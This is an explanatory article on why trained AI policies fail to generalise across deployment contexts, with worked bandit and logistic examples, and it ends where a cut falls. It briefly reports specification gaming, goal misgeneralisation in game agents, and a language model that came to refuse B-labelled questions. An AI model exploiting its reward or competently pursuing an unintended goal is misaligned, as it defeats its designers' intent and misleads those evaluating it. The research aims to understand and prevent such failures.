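# Why AI models fail to generalise across deployment contexts: what training gradients teach a policy and what they leave out

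## The argument and the terms it needs

Designers train an AI model for certain circumstances, and people then use it in others. When its behaviour does not carry over as the designers intended, researchers call this a failure to generalise. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case. The company rewarded a playful style under an optional ChatGPT persona, "Nerdy", and unknowingly gave high scores to metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Mentions of these creatures then rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the persona as in answers with it.

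Training changes a model only through calculations on sampled examples, so the designers' intentions affect those calculations only where the examples reflect them. There was therefore little reason to expect the habit to stay within the Nerdy persona, even though the reward applied only there.

### How training changes a model

A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what a model observes to what it does. A chatbot observes the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, including the user's latest question, and writes the next piece of text. The policy is encoded in the model's *parameters*, or weights, a very long list of numbers that training changes.

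Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining), then shape its behaviour in post-training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they collect prompts together with the answers they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores each one, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.

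Both methods move the weights along a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change of the parameters most improves the score on the sampled training data. The formula for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for reinforcement learning of this kind, shows what goes into such a step. Apart from a term that shrinks the parameters slightly each time, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, write it as

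$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} R(a_j, z_j)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_k}(a_j \mid z_j)$$

Here θ is the list of parameters, B the number of samples in a batch, z a sampled context, a the action the current policy π took in that context, R the reward, and η a small number that sets the step size. The last factor is the direction that makes the sampled action more probable in its context, and each sample moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. Nothing else appears in the formula. Supervised fine-tuning has the same form, with the target answer in place of the sampled action and a constant in place of the reward.

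*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations sampled in training and those the model meets in deployment. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) points out that some shift is inevitable when developers post-train on a curated set of tasks. *Context disaster*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the problem with two barrels. Random draws from barrel A support statistical guarantees about further draws from A, but not about draws from barrel B. If the barrels are similar, draws from A may still tell us something about B, but no number of draws from A can establish how similar they are. The entry is concerned with an AI that grows more capable between testing and use, but the illustration applies to any distribution shift.

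### The argument in steps

1. The training algorithm computes every update from sampled data: situations, outputs, and rewards or target answers.
2. The designers' purpose is not among these data. It affects an update only if some feature of the sampled situations expresses it and the reward, or the target answer, depends on that feature.
3. Training therefore settles on whatever dependence on context improves the score from where the parameters stand, whether or not the designers had that dependence in mind.
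4. Deployment brings situations in which different dependences lead to different behaviour, and so reveals which one the policy acquired.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which implicitly requires the policy to be able to observe the feature. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) distinguishes context-oblivious policies, which receive only the state of the environment, from context-aware policies, which also receive the context. In its toy example, context and action are each 0 or 1, and an action earns the reward exactly when it differs from the context. If the two contexts are equally common, a policy that cannot observe the context earns half the available reward on average, whatever it does.

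Even when a policy can observe the feature, it may not learn to depend on it. Suppose every training prompt opens with the line "you are talking to customers, so be formal", and the reward always favours formal answers. The policy can read the line, but the rules "be formal when told to" and "be formal" earn the same reward. To distinguish them, training would need some prompts that lack the line and reward something else. The Nerdy reward had a related gap, because it applied only under the persona and neither rewarded nor penalised goblins elsewhere.

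On step 3, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a very capable model would not necessarily adopt its developers' goals just because it understood them. The model does not select its own goals. A simple optimisation algorithm selects them, favouring low error in training and whatever fits its *inductive biases*, the built-in leanings of the architecture and the algorithm, for example towards simple rules. A model may represent its developers' wishes quite accurately, but that knowledge changes an update only if acting on it changes the score.

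### Where the idea comes from

An earlier version of the argument comes from evolutionary psychology. In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that natural selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation" and tailor its behaviour to what that situation requires. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, developed the idea using the example of taste. Human taste buds steered people towards sugar and fat when both were scarce, and because they have not changed with the surroundings, they now steer people towards ice cream. He also compared adaptations with tools, noting that a screwdriver's purpose is a fact about its designer's state of mind and that a Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw.

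Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applied this way of thinking to reinforcement learning. He argued that reward mechanically makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and that a system trained on reward will not necessarily come to want it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that goes along with it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. A note he added later restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. He also acknowledged that he had not yet tried to analyse what pretraining changes. This gap matters when applying the essay to chatbots, because a language model already has many context-dependent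 habits when reinforcement learning begins.

The comparison with evolution is limited because taste buds evolved before supermarkets existed, whereas developers can include situations that resemble deployment in the training set. The taste bud example therefore supports step 2 well, but it is rather weak evidence for pessimism about what training can achieve.

### Two senses of "local"

Turner calls the updates that reward provides local. The word can mean two things, and the argument needs both.

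Updates are local in the parameters because the gradient describes only how small changes to the current weights would affect the score. It does not point towards a much better policy if every small step towards that policy lowers the score. Updates are also local to the data because only sampled situations contribute to the gradient.

Either limit can hold without the other. An algorithm that searched every possible setting of the weights and returned the one with the best training score would avoid the limit on the parameters. But that score still couldn't distinguish the intended rule from a rival that scores equally well on the same data. Conversely, even if the training set contained every situation that will arise in deployment, gradient steps might still stall at a policy that handles the common situations and fails the rare ones. Chen and colleagues find this in a small model where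 large parameters are penalised.

Locality to the data describes where an update's information comes from and does not limit the update's effects. The same weights produce the model's behaviour everywhere, so an update from one situation can alter behaviour in others, including situations that nobody sampled. *Spillover* is the unwanted form of this, in which a behaviour trained in one context appears in others where the designers did not mean it to apply. Developers also depend on the wanted form. Ngo and colleagues mention InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French.

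### What happens after training stops

A model with fixed weights follows no gradient in deployment. Nothing computes one. The model carries what earlier gradients left in it, and that is all the influence training has from then on. (Ngo and colleagues assume separate training and deployment phases for simplicity. A developer who goes on training a model in use starts the argument again at step 1, with new samples.)

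*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that did so. An "anti-expert" then took the expert's place and visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it too, even though it could observe the negative reward it was collecting. After training, a negative reward is just another observation, and it changes the agent's behaviour only if training produced a policy that responds to negative rewards.

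Some policies do respond to new environments. Chen and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to write notes about its environment and read them in later tasks. In one grid game, the meaning of the four move commands changed between environments, so the model always had to guess on its first attempt. Training raised success on the first attempt from about 18% to 45%. On the fourth task in the same environment, when the model could read its own notes, training raised success from 28% to 76%. The paper correctly describes the learning during deployment as gradient-free, but the model learned to take useful notes through gradients, from samples in which the notes helped.

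### Lost capability and misdirected capability

A model that does badly under distribution shift may have lost the ability to do well, or it may have kept the ability and used it for something else. Ngo and colleagues call it *capability misgeneralisation* when a policy acts incompetently outside its training distribution. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the policy competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The usual example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). A video-game agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was later placed elsewhere, the agent skilfully ran past it to the right-hand end.

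Langosco and colleagues also give a formal criterion, which compares two probabilities for the path τ that the policy traces through the new environment. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if it came from a policy that had not been optimised for anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. For this to happen, they say, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a *proxy goal*, one that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but a different reward elsewhere. Neither condition is rare, and the two together do not guarantee the failure.

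Shah and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralisation can arise even when the reward function is correct. This distinguishes it from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly chosen reward, and the two have different remedies. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the world model should make the policy more competent, but if the reward estimate is skewed, it also makes the policy better at pursuing the wrong goal.

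Some failures fit neither description. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on answers from two invented characters. One answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions alone, accuracy on those rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B-labelled questions fell from 0.40 to zero. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model cannot have lost the ability to answer them. But refusing whatever carries the label B is hardly a goal. The model's behaviour came to depend on context in the wrong way, which can happen with or without a goal behind it.

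### A weak claim and a strong one

The four steps support the weak claim that a policy depends on context in the intended way only as far as the data make that dependence matter. "The data" includes data from earlier training, since pretraining text already ties many behaviours to many contexts. The steps do not support the stronger claim that learned policies ignore context.

In one sense, the weak claim is close to a truism, because two teams that start with the same weights and run the same algorithm on the same samples end up with the same model, whatever each team intended. The claim becomes informative as a prediction about degree: if developers make the reward depend more on a feature, the policy should come to depend on it more. Experiments could refute this prediction by showing that such changes to the data generally leave policies unchanged, or that policies regularly treat context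 as their designers hoped without training data that would produce that behaviour. A single case of the second kind would be weak evidence, because inductive biases sometimes happen to favour the intended rule.

One policy that learns through gradient training to use context as intended is enough to refute the strong claim. Chen and colleagues provide an example, with a proof. Their small model has two contexts, each with its own best action, and when both contexts are equally common, REINFORCE converges on a policy that picks the right action in each. Barzdukas and colleagues' model is also evidence against the strong claim because its behaviour depends entirely on a label, although earlier fine-tuning had introduced that dependence.

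Training can produce *context-insensitivity*, which is behaviour that does not vary with a feature the designers meant it to depend on. It can also produce a policy that follows an *incidental cue*, a feature that accompanied the right behaviour in training but was not the reason it was right, or a policy that uses context as intended. The mixture of training situations strongly influences which of these happens. Chen and colleagues show that when one context is much more common than the other, the same algorithm in the same small model develops a preference for the action that suits the common context, and for a long stretch of training the policy can choose that action in both contexts.

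## Theory: how unbalanced training produces a policy that ignores context

Chen and colleagues found this preference in a *contextual bandit*, a one-step decision problem. The agent sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward, and then the next round starts afresh. Their model has two contexts, two actions and four parameters, so it is small enough to work through by hand.

### The model

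Each context is a pair of numbers, either $z^{(1)} = (0.6, 0.4)$ or $z^{(2)} = (0.4, 0.6)$. The environment draws the first with probability ρ and the second with probability 1 − ρ. The agent observes both numbers, then chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives the matching entry as its reward. The better choice is therefore action 1 in the first context and action 2 in the second, and it earns 0.6 instead of 0.4.

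The policy gives action 1 the score $w_1 z_1 + b_1$ and action 2 the score $w_2 z_2 + b_2$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two actions, only the difference between the scores matters:

$$\pi_\theta(a=1 \mid z) = \sigma(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ multiply the context, so their contribution changes with it. The biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ contribute the same amount in both contexts. If $b_1$ exceeds $b_2$, the policy has an *action prior*, a preference for action 1 that is the same in every context.

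In each context, the *margin* is the amount by which the right action's score exceeds the wrong action's:

$$m_1 = 0.6w_1 - 0.4w_2 + b_1 - b_2, \qquad m_2 = -0.4w_1 + 0.6w_2 - b_1 + b_2$$

The policy picks the right action with probability σ(m₁) in the first context and σ(m₂) in the second, which gives the expected reward

$$J_\rho = 0.4 + 0.2\,[\rho\,\sigma(m_1) + (1-\rho)\,\sigma(m_2)]$$

With very large batches and very small steps, REINFORCE follows the gradient of this expression smoothly. Writing a dot for the rate of change, and A and B for the pulls of the two contexts, $A = \rho\,\sigma'(m_1)$ and $B = (1-\rho)\,\sigma'(m_2)$, the gradient flow is

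$$\dot w_1 = 0.2\,(0.6A - 0.4B), \quad \dot w_2 = 0.2\,(-0.4A + 0.6B), \quad \dot b_1 = -\dot b_2 = 0.2\,(A - B)$$

The slope σ′(m) equals σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). It is largest, at 1/4, when the policy gives both actions equal probability, and it shrinks towards zero as the probability of either action approaches 1, even if that action is wrong.

### The first step

Suppose all four parameters start at zero, so the policy chooses at random, and the first context comes up 80% of the time. Then A = 0.2 and B = 0.05. The first weight increases at a rate of 0.02 and the second decreases at 0.01, while $b_1$ increases at 0.03 and $b_2$ decreases at 0.03. These changes raise the common context's margin at a rate of 0.076 and lower the rare context's margin at a rate of 0.074. The policy gets worse in the rare context from the first step, even though the gradient includes the rare context's rewards correctly.

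It helps to split the two margins into their average, $u = (m_1 + m_2)/2$, and half their difference, $p = (m_1 - m_2)/2$. The average u measures how far the policy uses context, and p measures its overall preference for action 1, including the part that the weights carry. The equations above become

$$\dot u = 0.004\,(A + B), \qquad \dot p = 0.5\,(A - B)$$

At the start of training, use of context grows at a rate of 0.001 regardless of the mixture. The preference grows at 0.125(2ρ − 1), which is 0.075 when ρ = 0.8. Even a very small imbalance makes the preference grow faster than use of context, and the rare context's margin initially falls whenever ρ exceeds 0.504.

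The preference has this advantage because the two contexts look alike. An update that raises action 1's score in one context raises it almost as much in the other. The weights can separate the contexts only by the small difference between 0.6 and 0.4, so the coefficient on the preference is 125 times the coefficient on use of context.

When ρ = 1/2, the two pulls cancel in the equation for p. The biases stay at zero, the two weights grow together, and the probability of the right action rises towards 1 in both contexts. This is the convergence result mentioned earlier, and it depends on exact symmetry in both the starting point and the data.

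### What ignoring context costs

A policy that always chooses action 1 earns 0.4 + 0.2ρ. At ρ = 0.8 it earns 0.56, while a policy that uses context perfectly earns 0.60 and one that chooses at random earns 0.50. If deployment reverses the mixture to ρ = 0.2, the policy that uses context still earns 0.60, but the constant policy falls to 0.44, which is worse than chance.

More generally, in a one-step problem the cost of ignoring context is

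$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\max_a R(a,z)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_z\big[R(a,z)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward from picking the best action for each context, and the second is the average reward from the best single action. They are equal when one action is best everywhere, and then a policy loses nothing by ignoring context. In the bandit, ignoring context lowers the average reward by 0.2 times the probability of the rarer context. This shortfall is largest when the contexts are equally common and shrinks to zero as one of them disappears from training. Imbalance weakens the incentive to use context and also hides the failure, because a test on the training mixture shows a shortfall of only 0.04.

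### Why the collapse is temporary, and how long it lasts

Chen and colleagues prove that without weight decay, for any ρ strictly between 0 and 1, the policy eventually learns the right action in both contexts. The pulls A and B are both positive, so u, the policy's use of context, never stops growing. The preference p grows only while A exceeds B. When the policy is nearly certain of action 1 in both contexts, it is still slightly less certain in the rare one, where the weights favour action 1 less strongly. The slope is therefore larger in the rare context, by a factor of about $e^{2u}$. When that factor exceeds ρ/(1 − ρ), the rare context's pull exceeds the common one's and p begins to fall. At ρ = 0.8, this happens when u reaches about 0.69.

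In the long run, the margins approach log(ρt/125) and log((1 − ρ)t/125), where t is training time. Both grow without limit, but a gap between them remains. The first bias settles at

$$b_1 = -b_2 \to 0.2\,\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

which is about 0.28 at ρ = 0.8. This lasting action prior no longer decides the policy's choices, because the weights have outgrown it.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. Dividing the equation for p by the equation for u gives

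$$\frac{dp}{du} = 125\,\frac{A - B}{A + B}$$

so the preference can climb a long way while u creeps up to the turning point. All the while the slopes, and with them the speed of learning, shrink roughly as $e^{-p}$. Solving the equations approximately gives the following values, where the last column is the time until the right action is again the likelier one in the rare context.

| Share of the common context (ρ) | Peak of the preference p | Approximate time to recovery |
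|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 11 | several million |
| 0.8 | 28 | 10¹⁴ |

For comparison, Chen and colleagues simulated 800,000 updates with a step size of 0.02, or 16,000 units of time on this scale. At ρ = 0.8, their policy still favoured action 1 in both contexts at the end. The collapse is mathematically temporary, but no one would train the policy long enough to see it end.

Sampling makes recovery even harder. REINFORCE learns about action 2 in the rare context only by comparing its results with those of action 1, and a collapsed policy almost never takes action 2. The gradient flow includes even the rarest attempts because it averages over infinitely many samples, but a real batch of 128 would usually contain none.

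### How weight decay makes the collapse permanent

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which amounts to subtracting a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of their squares from the reward. Chen and colleagues use it as a stand-in for limited capacity, since without it the weights can grow for ever. For given values of u and p, the smallest possible penalty is

$$25\lambda u^2 + \tfrac{1}{5}\lambda p^2$$

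By this measure, making the policy use context therefore takes a parameter change 125 times as large as giving it an equally strong preference for one action. The reason is again that the contexts are similar. A small change in the biases shifts the choice in every context, but the weights have to be large before an input difference of 0.2 affects it.

With λ = 0.0001, decay erases an unsupported parameter over about 10,000 units of time. At ρ = 0.6 the policy recovers from its early preference well before then. At 0.7 or 0.8 it would need far longer, and decay removes the slowly accumulating use of context before u can reach the turning point. The policy comes to rest there, still strongly preferring the common action. (The same happens with the actions exchanged when ρ is 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2.)

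Chen and colleagues trained 11 policies from zero in this way, with ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and evaluated each on all 11 mixtures. The policy trained at ρ = 0.5 scored 0.5693 on every mixture, including the penalty. It chose the right action about 93% of the time in both contexts, because decay stopped the margins from growing further. The policies trained at 0.4 and 0.6 were almost as steady, and they beat the balanced policy by only about 0.0003 on their own training mixtures. Those trained at 0.3 or below, or at 0.7 or above, favoured one action in both contexts, so their scores varied with the mixture.

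At 0.7 and 0.8, the stuck policy is not the best one for its own training data. Solving for the resting point at 0.8 gives a penalised score of about 0.559, below the balanced policy's 0.569 on the same mixture. Gradient steps cannot move from the stuck policy to the balanced one because every small change lowers the score, which is the limit on locality in the parameters described earlier. At 0.9, however, a nearly constant policy scores about 0.579, more than the balanced one, so even an optimiser that could search every parameter setting would not choose the balanced policy.

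Studies of example weighting found a similar role for regularisation, meaning penalties and other restraints on fitting the data. Developers sometimes multiply the loss on rare examples to make them count for more. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that the effect of these weights fades as unregularised networks continue training, and that an L2 penalty, the kind used in the bandit, partly restores it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains that strong regularisation and early stopping both keep the parameters from growing without limit. Early stopping matters here because a developer who stops training during the collapse gets the collapsed policy with or without decay. These studies concern supervised learning, where the network usually ends up fitting every example, so they support the role of decay but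 provide little evidence about how long a collapse lasts under REINFORCE.

### When one policy can serve every context

The bandit's contexts require opposite actions, but many real contexts do not, and a policy that ignores those may do well. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) analyses both cases for an agent that must travel to a goal. The context is the goal's location, which an "unaware" policy does not observe. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it comes within a fixed radius of the goal, and the episode then ends. Each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

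If the goals are far apart, an unaware policy has to visit them one after another. Suppose there are N goals, all equally far from the start, with at least d steps between any two. The policy reaches the first goal as fast as an informed agent would, the second at least d steps late, the third at least 2d steps late, and so on. Averaging the discounted rewards limits its share of the best achievable value to

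$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{Nd}}{1-\gamma^{d}}$$

With four goals and γ = 0.99, this share is about 87% when the goals are 10 steps apart and 39% when they are 100 steps apart. As the distance grows, the share falls towards 1/N, which is what a policy would get by pursuing only one goal.

If the goal regions all overlap, the unaware policy can head straight for the intersection. This wastes at most τ steps, the number needed to cross one radius, so the policy keeps a share of at least $\gamma^{\tau}$ however many goals there are. For τ = 5 and γ = 0.99, that is 95%.

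The theorem shows only that both kinds of context set exist, and most sets will lie somewhere between. Beukman and colleagues' simulations suggest that the distinction is also useful outside the theorem's setting. In one, the context was a number that scaled the effect of the agent's action. When it was always positive, an unaware policy did only slightly worse than one that received the context as an extra input. When it could also be negative, the same action had opposite effects in different contexts, and the unaware policy failed completely. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, an unaware policy eventually handled poles of different lengths about as well as policies that received the context. But it needed more than 600,000 training steps to reach an average reward of 400, while most of the others took fewer than 100,000.

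These policies ignored context because they could not observe it, whereas the bandit's policy observes context and learns to disregard it. Once either policy's behaviour stops varying with context, the loss in performance is the same. A developer planning a deployment can therefore ask whether one way of behaving would serve all its contexts and, if not, whether the training mixture provides enough training signal for the policy to learn to distinguish them. In the bandit, no single way of behaving serves all contexts.

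### From four parameters to large networks

The bandit shows that a policy can end up ignoring context even when it observes the context perfectly, has enough parameters to use it and receives a correct reward. It does not show how often this happens in large networks. The threshold near 0.7 depends on the inputs, the starting point and the value of λ. If the inputs for the two contexts were (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the rewards unchanged, the factor of 125 would fall to 5, and the collapse at ρ = 0.8 would be shallow and brief. Some of a large language model's many internal features may separate two contexts whose text looks nearly identical.

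Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a similar bandit under REINFORCE, but with equally common contexts that the policy could distinguish clearly. The two contexts had separate weights and shared only a bias, yet that bias was enough for an improvement in one to undo progress in the other. When the policy started slightly better in one context, it often mastered that context first, then stalled for a long time before learning the other. So even with balanced data, a policy that starts with a strong preference, as a pretrained language model may, can keep it for a long time.

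Schaul and colleagues found that the policy stalled only when shared parameters made the contexts interfere and the policy's own behaviour determined what it learned next. Supervised training of the same policy removed the stall, because each label gives the right answer even when the policy is unlikely to produce it. In Chen and colleagues' bandit, supervised training at ρ = 0.8 would still favour action 1 at first, but the probability of choosing it would level off at about 80% in both contexts, matching the frequency of the labels. The weights would then start to separate the contexts. Under REINFORCE, the probability doesn't level off at 80%, because always choosing action 1 earns more reward than any other policy that ignores context.

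Larger supervised networks do go through this early phase. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks first give every input the same answer, the average of the training labels, and only later distinguish between inputs. They proved this for simple linear networks with bias terms and observed it in image classifiers. Image classifiers without bias terms did the same, unless the experimenters removed the correlations between images of different classes. Likewise, deleting both of the bandit's biases would lower the factor of 125 only to 25, because the contexts still overlap.

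The early harm to the rare case also appears beyond the bandit. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call it the "minority initial drop". They show that a small gradient step is sure to improve a class only if

$$1 + C\cos\alpha > 0$$

where α is the angle between the two classes' gradients and C is the size of the other class's gradient divided by that of its own. For the bandit's rare context at ρ = 0.8, C starts at 4 and the cosine is about −0.98, so the condition fails by a wide margin. In their experiment with 60 examples of one class for each example of the other, the network soon recognised every example of the common class and none of the rare one. Rescaling the two gradients to equal size removed the drop when each step used the whole dataset. With small batches, rescaling alone was not enough, because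 the few rare examples in a batch gave a noisy direction.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) gives one measurement of how long such a phase lasts in a deep network. In its experiment, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on the majority group alone and then continued on the full data, about 3% of which came from the minority. The network took 469 passes through the data to settle at a nearby solution that took both groups into account, although its parameters moved by only about 0.6% of their overall size. The paper's theory attributes the delay to very small gradients near the majority-only solution. Because the experiment started from that solution by design, it measures how long the network takes to leave it, not how often ordinary training ends up there.

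All three studies of larger networks concern supervised learning, so they are better evidence for the early preference than for the lasting trap, which depends on a policy that generates its own training data. Schaul and colleagues suspect that the trap explains some stalls in video-game agents, but note that many complex tasks show no such stalls, possibly because common training techniques prevent them. They suggest a direct test for cases where the contexts are known. A developer tracks performance in each context, looks for one that stalls while another improves, and then trains a separate network for each context on the same fixed data. If the stalled context then improves without delay, interference between the contexts probably caused the stall.

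## Theory: when training data cannot tell two rules apart

The bandit's data favoured the policy that uses context, though training might take an impossibly long time to find it. In other cases, an unintended rule scores just as well on the data as the intended one. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two, so the learning procedure determines which rule the model learns.

### Underspecification

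In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the training distribution that developers set aside for testing. A developer who looks only at these test scores has no reason to prefer one of the predictors, even if they behave very differently on data from other distributions.

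One of their illustrations is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. If cases grow at 0.3 per day, β = 1.3 with D = 1 fits as well as β = 0.4 with D = 10. With the first pair, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 40%. Gradient descent returns one pair or another depending on its starting value of D.

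D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the incidental cue improves predictions in training. They mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which could draw on information missing from the image, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse. When a pipeline is underspecified, the intended rule scores as well as the alternatives, so developers can require it without losing accuracy on the training distribution.

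"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment with 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed used in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The paper also covers 100 versions of the language model BERT, trained to judge how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the standard test, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

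This is good evidence that ordinary test scores leave a lot undetermined, but weaker evidence about why models fail under distribution shift. Average accuracy on pixelated images was only 19.7%, so the shift lowered every copy's accuracy by around 56 points, while the seed made a difference of two or three. Most of the failure was common to all the runs. Retraining with new seeds exposes an ambiguity in the data only if different runs resolve it differently, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative. If the learning procedure always resolves the ambiguity the same way, the copies will agree but may all be wrong.

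### A two-feature example

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Each training example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The intended feature has size 1 and the incidental cue has size 3, and both always have the same sign as the label, so $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 3y$. A logistic model predicts +1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive. Its margin on an example, and the loss that training reduces, are

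$$m = y\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2), \qquad \ell = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

Any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 > 0$ classify every training example correctly. The rules differ only on examples where the cue is reversed ($x_2 = -3y$).

| Rule | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Margin in training | Margin with the cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Cue only | (0, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| Gradient descent from zero | in ratio 1 : 3 | proportional to 1 + 9 = 10 | proportional to 1 − 9 = −8 |

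Gradient descent reaches the solution in the last row because each step moves the weights by a multiple of the features, which are always in the ratio 1 to 3. When the cue is reversed, it therefore contributes nine times as much to the model's output score as the intended feature, in the opposite direction. A model that gives the right label a probability of 99% in training gives it a probability of only about 2.5% when the cue is reversed. The random seed does not affect this result.

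For a cue of size k, the reversed margin is proportional to 1 − k², so the model misclassifies the reversed examples whenever the cue is larger than the intended feature. The cue's size can depend on an arbitrary choice of measurement scale. Dividing the cue by 6 would leave the same information in the data, but the resulting model would classify the reversed examples correctly.

### How the procedure chooses

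Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which rule wins in general for linear models of this kind. If some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly, the weights under gradient descent grow without limit, but their direction settles. After t steps they are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to every margin being at least } 1$$

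where the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The vector ŵ is the *maximum-margin* solution. Among all rules of a given length, it keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. In the two-feature example it is (0.1, 0.3), again in the ratio 1 to 3. Neither the margin nor the length of the weights appears in the loss, so this preference comes from the algorithm.

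The weights approach the same direction from any starting point, but extremely slowly, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/log t, where t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. By the theorem, a model that starts at (10, 0), relying strongly on the intended feature, will still end up with weights in the ratio 1 to 3 and fail on reversed examples. Solving the equations shows that it first gets a reversed example wrong when t is about 600 million. A model that already follows the intended rule can therefore keep it through any realistic amount of training on ambiguous data. This may be one reason pretrained models sometimes generalise better than their fine-tuning data would justify.

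Other algorithms reach different solutions. Soudry and colleagues explain that coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares. In the example, this gives the weights (0, 1/3), a rule that uses only the cue. They also note that adaptive methods such as Adam, a popular neural-network optimiser, change which solution training reaches. The theory is less complete for deep networks, but *Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li extended the maximum-margin result in 2020 to a class of deep networks called homogeneous, and saw margins continue to grow on image data after the networks had fitted it.

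### Adding examples that break the tie

If we reverse the cue in a share p of the training examples, only rules that give the intended feature more weight than the cue classify every example correctly. The maximum-margin solution becomes (1, 0), which is exactly the intended rule, however small p is.

The start of training looks quite different. From zero, the first step moves the weights in the direction (1, 3(1 − 2p)), which changes the margin on reversed examples in proportion to

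$$1 - 9(1-2p) = 18p - 8$$

This is negative unless p exceeds 4/9, so even if 40% of the examples contradict the cue, the first step makes the model worse on them.

With p = 10%, the model misclassifies reversed examples for about 10 units of time, or 500 steps at a step size of 0.02. With p = 1%, it misclassifies them for about 150 units, or 7,500 steps. These delays are far shorter than the bandit's because the logistic loss, unlike REINFORCE, still gives a nearly full-strength gradient on an example that the model gets confidently wrong. But a developer who stops after 2,000 steps would have a good model with 10% counterexamples and a bad one with 1%, although the theorem gives both the same limit.

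### Gradient starvation

Deep networks also tend to stop learning a feature once another one explains the data. When a network classifies an example correctly with high confidence, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If the network can do this using one feature, little gradient remains for learning the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the idea for features of unequal strength.

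The formal definition concerns the network's response to each feature at the end of training. Write $z_j^*$ for the response to feature j and $s_i$ for the strength of feature i. Feature i starves feature j if

$$\frac{\partial z_j^*}{\partial (s_i^2)} < 0$$

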